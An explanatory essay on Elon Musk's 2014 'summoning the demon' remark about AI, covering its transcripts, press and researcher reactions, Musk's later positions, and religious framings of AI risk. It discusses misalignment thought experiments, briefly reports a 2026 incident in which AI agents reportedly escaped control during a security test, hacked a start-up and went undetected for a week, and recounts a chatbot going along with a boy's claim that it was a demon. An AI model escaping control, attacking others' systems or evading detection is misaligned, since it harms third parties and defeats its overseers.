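# Elon Musk's "summoning the demon" remark and religious framings of AI risk

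## What did Elon Musk say about AI and demons in 2014, and what does the comparison claim?

On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He was warning that people who build very capable AI may be wrong to think they can control it. The line became one of the most quoted warnings about AI. His references to pentagrams and holy water also gave critics reason to suspect that the warning was a religious idea expressed in technical terms. Whether that suspicion is fair depends partly on what Musk said and what the comparison commits him to, and many people who repeat the line have been careless about both.

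### The question and the answer

Musk made the remark at an event that had little to do with AI, a three-day symposium celebrating the hundredth year of MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics. The head of the department, Jaime Peraire, interviewed him on stage. MIT News' report, *AeroAstro turns 100*, covers his plan to land a rocket booster on a floating platform and his case for a settlement on Mars as "insurance" against human extinction, but omits the AI remark.

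An audience member asked Musk about AI a little over an hour and seven minutes into the video of the talk. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* gives the question in full. The questioner called AI "possibly the biggest gamechanger ever" and asked whether Musk planned to enter the field, what he thought of it in general, and whether it was anywhere near ready for wide use. Musk answered only the second part. He said people should be "very careful" about AI and guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat". He said there should be some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", to keep people from doing something very foolish. He then brought up the demon, describing stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control it. "Doesn't work out," Musk said. The audience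 laughed, according to the transcript that Salon's *We're summoning the demon* took from the technology site TechCrunch.

In everyday speech, an "existential threat" can be a threat to the survival of almost anything, such as a company or a newspaper. "Existential risk" has a narrower meaning, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's future. Musk very probably had the narrower meaning in mind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre, pointed out in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* that he had joined its advisory board some months before his remark.

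Musk was then jokingly asked whether this meant no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars. HAL is the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk answered that HAL "would be easy", a "puppy dog" next to what he was imagining. In the film, the only surviving astronaut disconnects HAL by hand, and Musk was presumably thinking of a machine that nobody could deal with so simply.

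When the next questioner asked about SpaceX and telecommunications, Musk had to ask her to repeat herself. Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* quotes his explanation: "I was just sort of thinking about the AI thing for a second." The article says he could not concentrate for a few minutes, but his own words suggest a shorter lapse. By the timings in Electrek's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was explaining his plans for Tesla's charging stations less than seven minutes after the AI question.

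### Which words did he use?

The published transcripts broadly agree, but they differ on what Musk said about regulation. In most of them he says, "I'm increasingly inclined to think that there should be some". Electrek's has "Increasingly scientists think there should be some", and The Register's *UNCHAINING DEMONS which might DESTROY HUMANITY* printed the same words. In the first version, Musk describes a slightly surprising change in his own view (Electrek itself found the call for government oversight "strangely uncharacteristic"). The second is a factual claim about what scientists think, for which he would have offered no support.

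The first version is almost certainly right. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), by a reporter who photographed Musk at the event, has "increasingly inclined". Emerj, which set out to collect Musk's actual statements because so many articles were quoting other articles, linked MIT's video and gives the shorter "I'm inclined to think", also in the first person. Electrek's text contains a plain error elsewhere. It has Musk refer to himself in the third person, saying that HAL would be easy to deal with "in comparison to the AI he's talking about". *Elon Musk Compares Building Artificial Intelligence To "Summoning The Demon"* (2014), apparently a repost of TechCrunch's transcript, puts those words in square brackets as an editor's explanation, and Electrek's text omits the brackets. "Inclined to" and "scientists" also sound similar enough in a recording of fast speech to explain the rest. By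 2017, The Register too was quoting "increasingly inclined", in *AI bots will kill us all!*.

The demon sentences vary less. Some transcripts have "You know those stories" and "Doesn't work out", while others have "In all those stories" and "Didn't work out". *A.I. "is our biggest existential threat"*, a text compiled from two Guardian articles, has the usual wording on regulation but combines "In all those stories" with "Doesn't work out". These differences matter little compared with the hedges. Musk said "if I had to guess" and "probably", whereas Vice's *Elon Musk* put the phrase "biggest existential threat there is" in quotation marks. None of the fuller transcripts end the phrase with "there is".

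Some coverage also changed Musk's "demon" to "devil", including the headline of ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'* and the list of Musk's earlier warnings in Holley's (2018) *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence*. The change affects the meaning of the comparison, because devils in stories usually come to bargain and Musk did not describe a bargain.

### What Musk had been saying since August

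Musk's demon remark followed two Twitter posts about AI. On 2 or 3 August 2014 (reported dates differ), he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. In a second post, which Emerj also reproduces, Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

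Musk made the other statement on 6 October, in a conversation with the writer Walter Isaacson at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco. This time he described how things might go wrong. He asked his listeners to imagine a machine engaged in "recursive self-improvement", meaning that it repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in capability to make the next. The machine's "utility function", the rule by which it scores outcomes and chooses among them, is harmful to humanity. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reports his example of a program for getting rid of spam email, which might conclude that the best way to do so is to get rid of the people who send it. Emerj compares this to Bostrom's 2003 case of an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which uses up everything on Earth, humans included, as material.

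Both stories are cases of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. The makers wanted clean inboxes or a reasonable supply of paperclips. The system they built pursues a similar goal, but its actions no longer serve what they wanted once it is powerful enough to act on a large scale. No person in either story intends harm, and neither system has harm as its goal.

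Musk told Isaacson that Mars would be a poor refuge from such a machine, since the catastrophe would probably reach people there too. Eighteen days later, in the MIT interview, he recommended a settlement on Mars as insurance against extinction. This is odd because, by his own account, the settlement would not protect people from the threat he ranked first.

Emerj suggests that Musk took the demon image from Daniel Suarez's techno-thriller *Daemon*, because a mention of the novel appears directly under Musk's August post on Bostrom. The evidence is thin, and stories about men with pentagrams are common enough that Musk hardly needed a particular source.

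### What the comparison claims

In Musk's story, a man summons a demon far stronger than he is. He has a pentagram, which in such stories marks a line the demon cannot cross, and holy water in case it does. He is sure these precautions will work, but they fail. The man stands for AI developers (or for everybody, since Musk said "we"), the demon for the system they build, and the pentagram and holy water for whatever safeguards they put around it.

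The man in the story has equipment and a plan to control the demon, and his mistake is trusting that plan. Vice's summary of the remark, that the demon is summoned "without a plan to control it", is therefore inaccurate. The comparison applies at least as much to developers who take safety seriously and believe they have dealt with it as to developers who ignore it.

Musk's comparison implies that the makers of very capable AI will tend to overrate their control over it. This is more about people than about machines, and it could be true even if every AI system so far had behaved perfectly.

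In his answer at MIT, Musk supports the comparison only with stories, which are poor evidence here. A tale in which the sorcerer calls up the demon, gets what he wanted and sends it home is hardly worth telling, so failures are common in the genre for reasons unrelated to how hard demons are to control. Musk was answering an unexpected question in front of an audience, and he was probably trying to make a point vivid rather than prove it. A more modest claim still holds, for bridges and medicines as well as AI, that a maker's confidence is weak evidence of the maker's control. If AI is a special case, it is because it may be much stronger than its maker, as Musk hinted in his reply about HAL. A first failure may then leave nobody able to try again.

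The comparison also doesn't explain why the pentagram fails. The man may have drawn it badly, or the demon may have persuaded him to step across the line. An engineer would want to know which, because a better drawing would not stop a persuasive demon. Musk's other October remark, about the spam filter, is silly but more informative, because it describes a mechanism that listeners can question. They can ask whether anyone would give a powerful system so crude a goal, or whether the system would understand what its makers had meant.

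The comparison also fits poorly with the request for regulation that Musk made just before it. The natural advice to someone about to summon a demon is to stop, but Musk asked only for oversight. He had also already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, and told CNBC in June that he did so to keep an eye on what was going on. It seems more likely that the comparison overstated his view than that he fully believed it and proposed so mild a remedy.

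### Other stories he could have told

Several older stories about creatures and powers that escape control are in common use, and they place the fault differently.

In the familiar genie story, the genie grants a wish to the letter and the wisher regrets it because the wish itself was flawed. Musk's spam filter and the paperclip maker are both genies of this sort, so within a month Musk had told a genie story and a demon story, which have different morals. The moral of the genie story is that it is hard to say what one wants. Making the genie perfectly obedient doesn't solve that problem, and a stronger bottle only gives the wisher more time.

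The golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life, and the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* both obey without judgment. The apprentice orders the broom to fetch water. The order is sensible, but he does not know the word to stop the broom, and when he chops it in two, both halves fetch water. The poem ends well only because the old sorcerer comes home and knows the word. It is hard to say who could stop a machine more capable than anyone alive.

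In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature begins with no ill will. It turns violent only after its maker runs away from it and other people drive it off. The fault lies in what happens after the creature is made, a stage missing from the demon story. The Register instead used Dr Faustus, who makes a bad bargain with the devil. He gets roughly what he was promised, then gives up what he agreed to. The comparison might suit a company that knowingly accepts a terrible risk in return for profit or power, but not the man with the pentagram, who expects to give up nothing.

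A demon exists before anyone summons it and is hostile by nature, so the summoner can decide only whether to call it and how to contain it. Neither trait applies to a machine that people build and train. Its makers choose the data, the goals they reward and the tests it must pass, so they can also try to shape what it is disposed to do, even if they choose badly. Someone guided by the demon comparison would put all their effort into not building the machine or into containing it, and would overlook the possibility of shaping its dispositions.

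The image of summoning is partly defensible, because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train the system and then test it to find out what it does, and sometimes it does things that nobody asked for. "Calling up" is not an absurd description of that. But this supports only the part of the comparison in which the summoner does not know what will appear. It gives no reason to expect hostility, and the spam filter example shows that a machine could be dangerous without it. Showing that what appears would be dangerous requires an argument about what capable systems would tend to do whatever their goals. One such argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being changed. Musk's answer at MIT included no argument of this kind.

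## How did the press and AI researchers respond, and what has Musk done since?

MIT's report on the symposium left out Musk's answer about AI, but the Washington Post covered it. According to Emerj, the Post did so before MIT put the video online, and many of the articles about the video drew far more views than the video did. Most people who formed an opinion of the remark probably based it on a few quoted sentences and hadn't heard the hour of talk about rockets.

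Musk made the remark on a Friday. CNNMoney ran a story about it that Sunday, and a user called bananas (2014) posted excerpts on the forum Democratic Underground in *Elon Musk warns against unleashing artificial intelligence 'demon'*. By Monday, TIME had covered the remark in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014), which credited the Post. The Christian Science Monitor published *Will the machines take over?* the same day.

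Most headlines used the word "demon", and some responses were jokes. The Daily Dot told readers to get their amulets and hooded robes ready for contacting Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. One comment under Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014) asked whether we should fear computers because Mickey Mouse lost control of some brooms, while The Register referred to Faust. Williams, in *Could It Be SATAN?!*, admitted at the end that the headline was a tease. Williams also gave readers a better argument than the MIT audience had heard, by supporting the demon remark with a quotation about recursive self-improvement that seems to come from Musk's conversation with Isaacson earlier that month.

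Nearly all of these outlets kept Musk's call for regulatory oversight in the body of the article, but none put it in the headline. Some made his remarks stronger. TIME turned his tentative suggestion into a call for an international regulatory framework, and his guess about the biggest threat into a warning "in no uncertain terms". The Independent's report, which survives as Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, omits the call for oversight but includes the standing ovation. About a year later, Emerj's *This Might Be the Real Tragedy About Elon Musk’s Fears* printed what it called the complete "over-quoted quote", which contained only the demon sentences.

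The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had Musk as an adviser, treated the remark as a serious warning. Its short notice quoted the remark together with his call for oversight and linked to the full talk. The notice contains no criticism, sign of embarrassment or explicit praise.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics offered arguments, but others were merely hostile. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a leading advocate of building human-level AI, likened Musk to the Taliban, partly as a joke, in an article he later replaced with a milder one.

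Adam Elkus, writing in Slate, objected to Musk's demon language. Subrealism's *don't fear artificial intelligence?* (2014) reproduces a passage in which he argues that mystical talk from someone like Musk harms people who already find computers bewildering and depend on specialists to fix them. He says it teaches them to fear what they might have learned to use, makes them more helpless, and widens the gap between those who build self-driving cars and those who will only ride in them.

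This could be true even if AI is as dangerous as Musk thinks, because it concerns the effects of the remark. But Elkus gives no evidence for the effect, and some frightened people may well want to learn more. He also seems to miss that the fool in Musk's story is the expert with the pentagram. A listener who took that lesson seriously would defer to specialists less. Elkus wanted something similar, and he agreed with Musk that AI "can't be left purely to the programmers".

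AI researchers were more concerned with whether machines could do what Musk feared. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, opened a lecture with Musk's line. Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, answered it by separating intelligence from autonomy. People have both, so we expect the two to go together. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, was brilliant at Go but could not decide to play anything else. A computer virus has no intelligence, yet it can do enormous damage because it spreads by itself. A weapon that decides whom to kill should frighten us because of its autonomy, which Etzioni thought remained under our control.

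The distinction is sound, but it is much less reassuring now than in 2017, because companies have chosen to give AI autonomy by selling agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped control during a security test and hacked a start-up, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). RT (2026), a Russian state outlet, later reported Musk's complaint that for a week nobody had detected the agents attacking the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was apparently the same incident. Etzioni had also wanted an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system, but a switch is of little use if nobody knows that a system needs to be switched off.

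Etzioni's lecture includes an example similar to Musk's spam filter. He imagines asking a voice assistant to free some space on his hard drive, and it deletes years of his data. He meant to illustrate that machines lacked common sense, but the story also shows how a system might do harm while following an order, which is most of what Musk needed to establish.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, accepted that AI might one day turn evil but thought that day was very far off. In early 2015, in the interview reprinted as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on the problem for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He repeated the line often, adding in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham,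 2016) that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one. By 2017 he was telling an audience that hype about evil AI covered up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, the sceptic Michael Shermer took the Mars line as a jab at Musk, who was trying to populate Mars.

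The comparison works only if the danger is remote. Ng's evidence in 2015 was that translation programs had read far more text than any person could and still translated far worse than people. That gap has since mostly closed. Testing models for dangerous behaviour and monitoring agents are now ordinary jobs at AI companies, so there is productive work to do. Ng's talk of AI becoming sentient or "evil" was irrelevant even then, because the spam filter is neither. He has not changed his mind, however. In 2023, after a number of AI scientists signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, he replied in a letter, *Existential Risk?*, that he respected many of them but still didn't get it.

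Edward Moore Geist raised a more historical objection in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the text, which Transcend reprinted as *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), he wrote that the claim that machines could gain "demonic powers" requires extraordinary evidence, and he thought the history of AI was evidence against it. In the 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, a program that could solve any fully specified puzzle, and tried to make it improve itself. It was bad at practical problems, because most are not fully specified. By the 1970s researchers had concluded that a program's power depended on what it knew and hardly at all on how it reasoned. If that is right, a machine cannot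 become superintelligent just by refining its own reasoning. Geist also expected diminishing returns from more computing power and data. He thought these limits would probably prevent a sudden superintelligence, though not human-level AI.

Some of Geist's argument has aged badly. He treats Simon and Newell's forecast as hubris. They predicted that a computer would soon become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem, and computers have now done both, though decades late. He also lists a machine that solves the protein folding problem among Bostrom's more colourful ideas. By 2020 AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that is not superintelligent, was predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Geist was right that knowledge matters, but he underestimated how much of it machines could absorb. AlphaFold learned from decades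 of such measurements, and language models get much of their ability from the text in their training data.

The word "demonic" is also part of why he demanded extraordinary evidence. The claim that a machine might plan and persuade much better than people do is still a large claim, but it sounds less supernatural. By comparing AI to a demon, Musk probably made his own case harder to prove.

Ryan Calo, a lawyer who works on robotics policy at the University of Washington, thought Musk was focusing on the wrong problem. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* reports his comment that such warnings are "always interesting" from a man who had built a self-driving car in which somebody died. Calo was presumably thinking of the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla running on Autopilot, which is a driver-assistance system, not a self-driving one. The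 charge of inconsistency is fair, but it is a weak reason to doubt the larger danger, because a driver who dies after trusting an automated system too much is a fairly good example of what the demon story warns about.

In a 2017 paper on AI policy, quoted in the Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win*, Calo also argued that claims of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people with no formal training in the field, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. This was doubtful even then. When Etzioni cited a survey of AI researchers against Bostrom, MIT Technology Review published a reply titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Calo's claim is no longer tenable now that scientists whom Ng respected have signed the 2023 statement.

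### From warning to building

Musk's first steps after the talk were consistent with his warning. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Although the pentagram in his story fails to control the demon, he cannot have thought that precautions against AI were bound to fail, since he was paying for research on them.

At the end of that year he co-founded OpenAI. *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence* (Love, 2016) describes a billion-dollar non-profit, evidently OpenAI, that Musk had started to prevent an evil AI from ending humanity. This was a bigger step than the gift because OpenAI was going to build AI as well as study its safety. Musk still kept warning about AI, and in 2017 he urged US governors to regulate it proactively. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning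 for U.S. Governors* recalled the demon remark in its coverage.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, followed the quotation with the news that Musk was now starting an AI company.

Musk may have abandoned the warning when it became inconvenient, or it may always have served his interests. When he sued OpenAI in 2024, Malik (2024), in *fear of democracy as fear of technology*, called the suit a power struggle within Silicon Valley and pointed to an old email in which Musk had answered "Yup" to the suggestion that OpenAI need not share its science. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna go further in their book *The AI Con*, in a passage that Religion News Service quotes. They write that some of those who warn of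 extinction, including Musk, use the danger to advertise how powerful the systems are and attract investment. This may fit 2023, but it fits 2014 poorly because Musk then had no AI company to advertise, only investments in other people's.

In an interview with The Economist in July 2026, Musk said he had concluded that superintelligence is inevitable and that trying to slow it down is pointless, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). He said one can be sad about this or "join the club". He added that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness into the far future, and that AI was now a necessary part of it. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reports that he nevertheless expects humans to lose charge of the world within ten years. In 2014 he had hoped that humans were more than a boot loader for digital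 superintelligence.

Musk still wants some oversight, though of a different kind. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary of the video, describes a scheme in which competing AI companies would examine each other's models for a week or two before release. Their findings would show when governments really needed to step in.

Musk has said that even if there were a button to stop AI, it would probably be better not to press it, because the most likely outcome is amazing abundance for everyone. The Russian news agency АПН reported this in *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026), its account of his interview with the Economist. In the same report, he puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20%. These statements are consistent, since abundance can be the most likely outcome even if the risk of extinction is 20%. Expecting abundance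 is a reason to want AI even if stopping it were easy, so his position goes further than the belief that nobody can stop AI. That belief alone would make joining in understandable, although someone who spends a fortune on building AI is helping to make it inevitable.

Musk has not taken back the claim that AI may destroy us, but he has changed his mind about what follows from it. Resignation explains only part of the change. He is still in the AI business. He has taken SpaceX public and plans to use Grok, his AI model, to make a "historically accurate" adaptation of the *Odyssey*.

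### The quotation in 2026

In September 2026, amid renewed debate about pausing AI development, Musk reminded the public that he had seen the danger early. *Маск напомнил о своем давнем предупреждении об угрозе искусственного интеллекта* (Карымова, 2026) reports that he reposted his August 2014 message comparing AI with nuclear weapons and noted only that it was twelve years old. He did not repeat the demon remark. That same month, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he responded to worries about AI by joking that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026).

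Journalists have kept Musk's demon remark in circulation. On 30 July 2026, a week after the Economist interview, the technology site TechRadar made it the "quote of the day". *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents it alongside the observation that many scientists and technology executives liken AI to a higher power. Musk was talking in 2014 about people who overestimate their control over what they make, so reading his words as a remark about gods is somewhat of a stretch.

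## What do scholars of religion find in this way of talking about AI?

Scholars of religion were studying comparisons between AI and higher powers years before Musk spoke at MIT. They began with people who looked forward to superintelligence, so the best-known theory in the field is mainly about hope.

Three of their terms need defining. Eschatology is teaching or belief about the end of the world, judgment and what follows. Apocalypticism is the belief that a new, usually perfect world will soon replace this flawed one. A Christian who expects a last judgment at some unknown date has an eschatology but is not apocalyptic. Millenarianism is the belief that society will be totally transformed, here through catastrophe. The word comes from Christ's thousand-year reign on earth in the Book of Revelation.

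Members of the Panacea Society, an apocalyptic and millenarian group that began in 1919, believed that the Garden of Eden had been in the English market town of Bedford, and they waited there for Christ to return. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, explain that the last member died in 2012 and that the society's money now supports charitable work and a centre for the study of such movements. In 2018 the centre held a conference in the society's garden on AI and the apocalypse.

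In everyday English, an apocalypse is a disaster. The Greek word means "revelation", and ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses encouraged people who were suffering by promising that God would soon put things right. "In the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative," Domenico Agostini, who studies these texts, says in an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline. Someone who calls Musk's remark apocalyptic may mean either sense, but the remark fits only the everyday one.

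### Apocalyptic AI

In the early 2000s Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, noticed that some popular books on AI followed the pattern of ancient apocalyptic texts. He named the pattern Apocalyptic AI and described it in a 2008 article and a 2010 book. In the ancient texts, good people suffer and feel alienated in a world where evil is strong. God is about to defeat evil and establish a perfect kingdom. People tainted by sin cannot live there as they are, so they receive glorified, angelic bodies.

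Geraci found the same three elements in the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) argues that their alienation comes from having a human body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and then die, and for Moravec the worst thing about death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". The new world is cyberspace after the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence rapidly overtakes ours. People enter it by uploading, or copying their minds into machines, where they can live for ever as software. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them so accurately that the copy is as good as the original.

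Most of these writers do not believe in God, and in their books evolution and the exponential growth of computing fill the role of God. Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* reports that Geraci told the Associated Press these writers "slide out God" and put in some cosmic law of science.

The likeness is close, and Kurzweil doesn't hide it. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. Geraci's belief that the old texts caused the new ones is harder to support. Most people want to avoid death, and someone who had never heard of the Book of Revelation might still think of copying a mind to do so.

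Geraci's better evidence comes from Japan, where Buddhism and Shinto allow objects to be sacred. When robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers offered flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Geraci connects these traditions with how readily the Japanese welcome robots into public life, and he thinks they show that the Western story is not the only one possible. This suggests that religious background affects attitudes toward robots, though Japan differs from the United States in many other ways.

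Musk's remark at MIT contains almost none of this. He was not weary of the present world and seemed worried about losing it. Nobody in his story gets a new body or a better place to live. In the ancient texts evil loses, as God planned from the start, whereas in Musk's story the demon wins. Yet he asked for oversight, which makes sense only if the outcome is still open. The Social Science Research Council, drawing on Geraci's 2008 article, adds that upheaval in AI stories of this kind is a necessary stage on the way to a new Eden, but Musk described no Eden after the upheaval. His remark is apocalyptic in the everyday sense, but Geraci's theory describes AI's optimists much better than it describes him.

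It fits Musk's position in 2026 better, since he sees superintelligence as inevitable and expects abundance for everyone, which is at least a new world and in some sense a destined one. But he also gives odds of extinction, which prophets don't usually do.

### Fear as well as hope

The anthropologist Beth Singler, who gave a keynote lecture at the Bedford conference, extended the analysis to people who fear AI. According to Geraci and Robinson, she argued that anxiety lies behind both the hopeful and the fearful visions.

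Singler's hopeful case was a two-day conference on transhumanism, the movement to overcome ageing, suffering and other human limits through technology. About 60 people attended, mostly young men studying philosophy or science at university. One speaker said humans had an ethical duty to phase out suffering by redesigning people to be happier from birth. Others discussed leaving Earth behind. Singler suggested to the organisers that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about God, which they strongly denied.

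Her example of fear was LessWrong, an online forum about human rationality where members often discuss the dangers of AI. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would have reason to punish anyone who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it. It could even recreate the dead as simulations and torment them forever. By this reasoning, just hearing the argument put a person at risk, so people named it Roko's Basilisk, after a mythical creature that was deadly to look at.

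Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and an AI safety researcher, banned the topic and wrote that the post had done "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Some members recognised a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because so much is at stake if God exists. Others said they had heard it all before in Sunday school. The idea resembles hell, yet in the forum's 2016 survey, 84.2% of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views.

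To explain such fears, Singler adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Soil that is harmless in a garden, for example, is disgusting in a bed. Singler proposes that AI disturbs people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they do not expect one. This fits the image of a demon well, since a demon is a mind from somewhere else. But it doesn't account for fear of Musk's spam filter, which would be frightening even if nobody thought it had a mind.

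Singler joined in the discussions at the conference, but on LessWrong she mostly read without posting. Her method is a good way to learn how people talk among themselves, but it cannot show how common their fears are, because she chose both groups as examples of apocalyptic thinking. Two cases also cannot show that anxiety comes before belief, since someone convinced by argument that AI might kill everyone would probably be anxious too. The Basilisk is an especially awkward example because its fame, which Yudkowsky's ban helped create, is poor evidence that many members believed in it.

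### Who binds whom?

Musk's story about a man with a pentagram has more to do with magic than with prophecy. In *A Demon in a Box?*, an article adapted from her book *The Unseen Internet*, the media scholar Shira Chess argues that people often talk about AI as if it were a spirit shut in a container. She draws the comparison from a wine cabinet that Kevin Mannis listed on eBay in 2003 with a warning that it held a dybbuk, a malicious spirit. Mannis admitted in 2021 that he had invented the story, but some of the cabinet's owners still insist that it is cursed.

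Chess puts Musk's demon in the same tradition as Bostrom's comparison of AI to a genie, and she shows that the tradition is much older than either. At an AI conference in 1977, four speakers, including the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, began the history of their field with the Greek god Hephaestus, who made mechanical helpers, and with the golem. They said that several scientists in the field came from families that traditionally claimed descent from the rabbi who made the golem. But grouping these stories together, as Chess does, obscures the difference between containing a demon and wording a wish to a genie.

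Chess makes a more original point about who is being bound. A magician binds a demon because it is stronger than he is, but the companies that build AI are powerful too. She quotes Damien Patrick Williams, who argues that these companies' "magic" binds the rest of society, especially marginalised people, without their knowledge or consent, and calls this a curse.

Musk's story has a summoner and a demon but leaves out the neighbours, who would also suffer if the demon got loose and who had no say in summoning it. Including them would have made his request for regulation easier to understand, because a government could act on their behalf.

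Chess is less convincing when she dismisses superintelligent AI as a fiction for investors. She quotes Douglas Rushkoff's joke that people who can't stream the launch of a presidential campaign are unlikely to create an AI that takes over humanity, but a company that is bad at livestreams can still be good at machine learning.

She also describes a real summoning ritual for computers. In 1990 Don Webb, a high priest of an occult group called the Temple of Set, wrote a rite to perform when logging in to a new online service. The user counts in binary, imagines a great black worm and calls on XaTuring, god of the internet. Webb did not try to bind XaTuring. He says he planned to give machines intelligence and then ask them to do nice things for him.

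### From figure of speech to real demons

Webb meant his ritual more seriously than Musk meant his pentagram. In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, Singler describes a range from the metaphorical to the metaphysical and warns that nobody can prove exactly where a given speaker belongs on it. Musk is almost certainly at the metaphorical end, since his audience laughed and his other example that month was a program for deleting spam.

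ELCA's *AI, Agency, and the Human Will*, a Lutheran essay, goes slightly further. It argues that the design and marketing of AI systems draw users into "evaluative domination", in which they unintentionally wrong themselves, and compares this with what early Christians wrote about demonic possession. The comparison is still an analogy, but it is more exact than Musk's because it concerns what happens to a person's will.

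Singler says it is unclear whether Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, means the literal Antichrist when he discusses the progress of AI. The theologian Ted Peters, in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), calls Thiel a "Christian apocalypticist" who wants rapid technological advance but fears helping the Antichrist. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver whom people follow willingly, so someone who took the idea literally would watch for a popular leader, whereas Musk was worried about a machine that escapes control.

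Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who founded a church for AI called Way of the Future, is also hard to place on Singler's range. In 2017 he argued that a machine able to do everything a god can do would be a god for all practical purposes. He seems to have meant this literally, but his claim involves nothing supernatural.

Some Christians believe real demons are involved. RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025) reports the conservative writer Rod Dreher's view that chatbots connect people to demons. In one video that Dreher investigated, a father described his son's conversation with a chatbot. The boy asked whether it was a disembodied spirit, and after some discussion it replied that it was a demon and its father was Satan, but that it was a nice demon. Chatbots learn from text that includes many stories about demons, and they tend to follow a questioner's lead, so one would expect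 roughly this answer even if no demon were involved.

Futurism's *Book of Chatbot* covers other Christian commentators who fear that AI is demonic, and quotes the question, "If the air is full of demons who hate you, why wouldn't AI be?" But if the air is full of demons, they could be in any machine, so this gives no special reason to fear AI. Futurism also doubts that everyone who spreads the idea is sincere, since exorcism has become popular entertainment.

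Other religious writers reject the idea or think it misses the point. Aleteia's *Could AI become possessed by a demon* (2025) answers from a Catholic perspective that demons can possess only humans, although spirits might use objects. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), the blogger religionprof worries less that AI will rebel than that people will worship something they have made. An essay excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation, apparently by Peters, calls the question of possession an "unnecessary detour" that does not help anyone understand evil.

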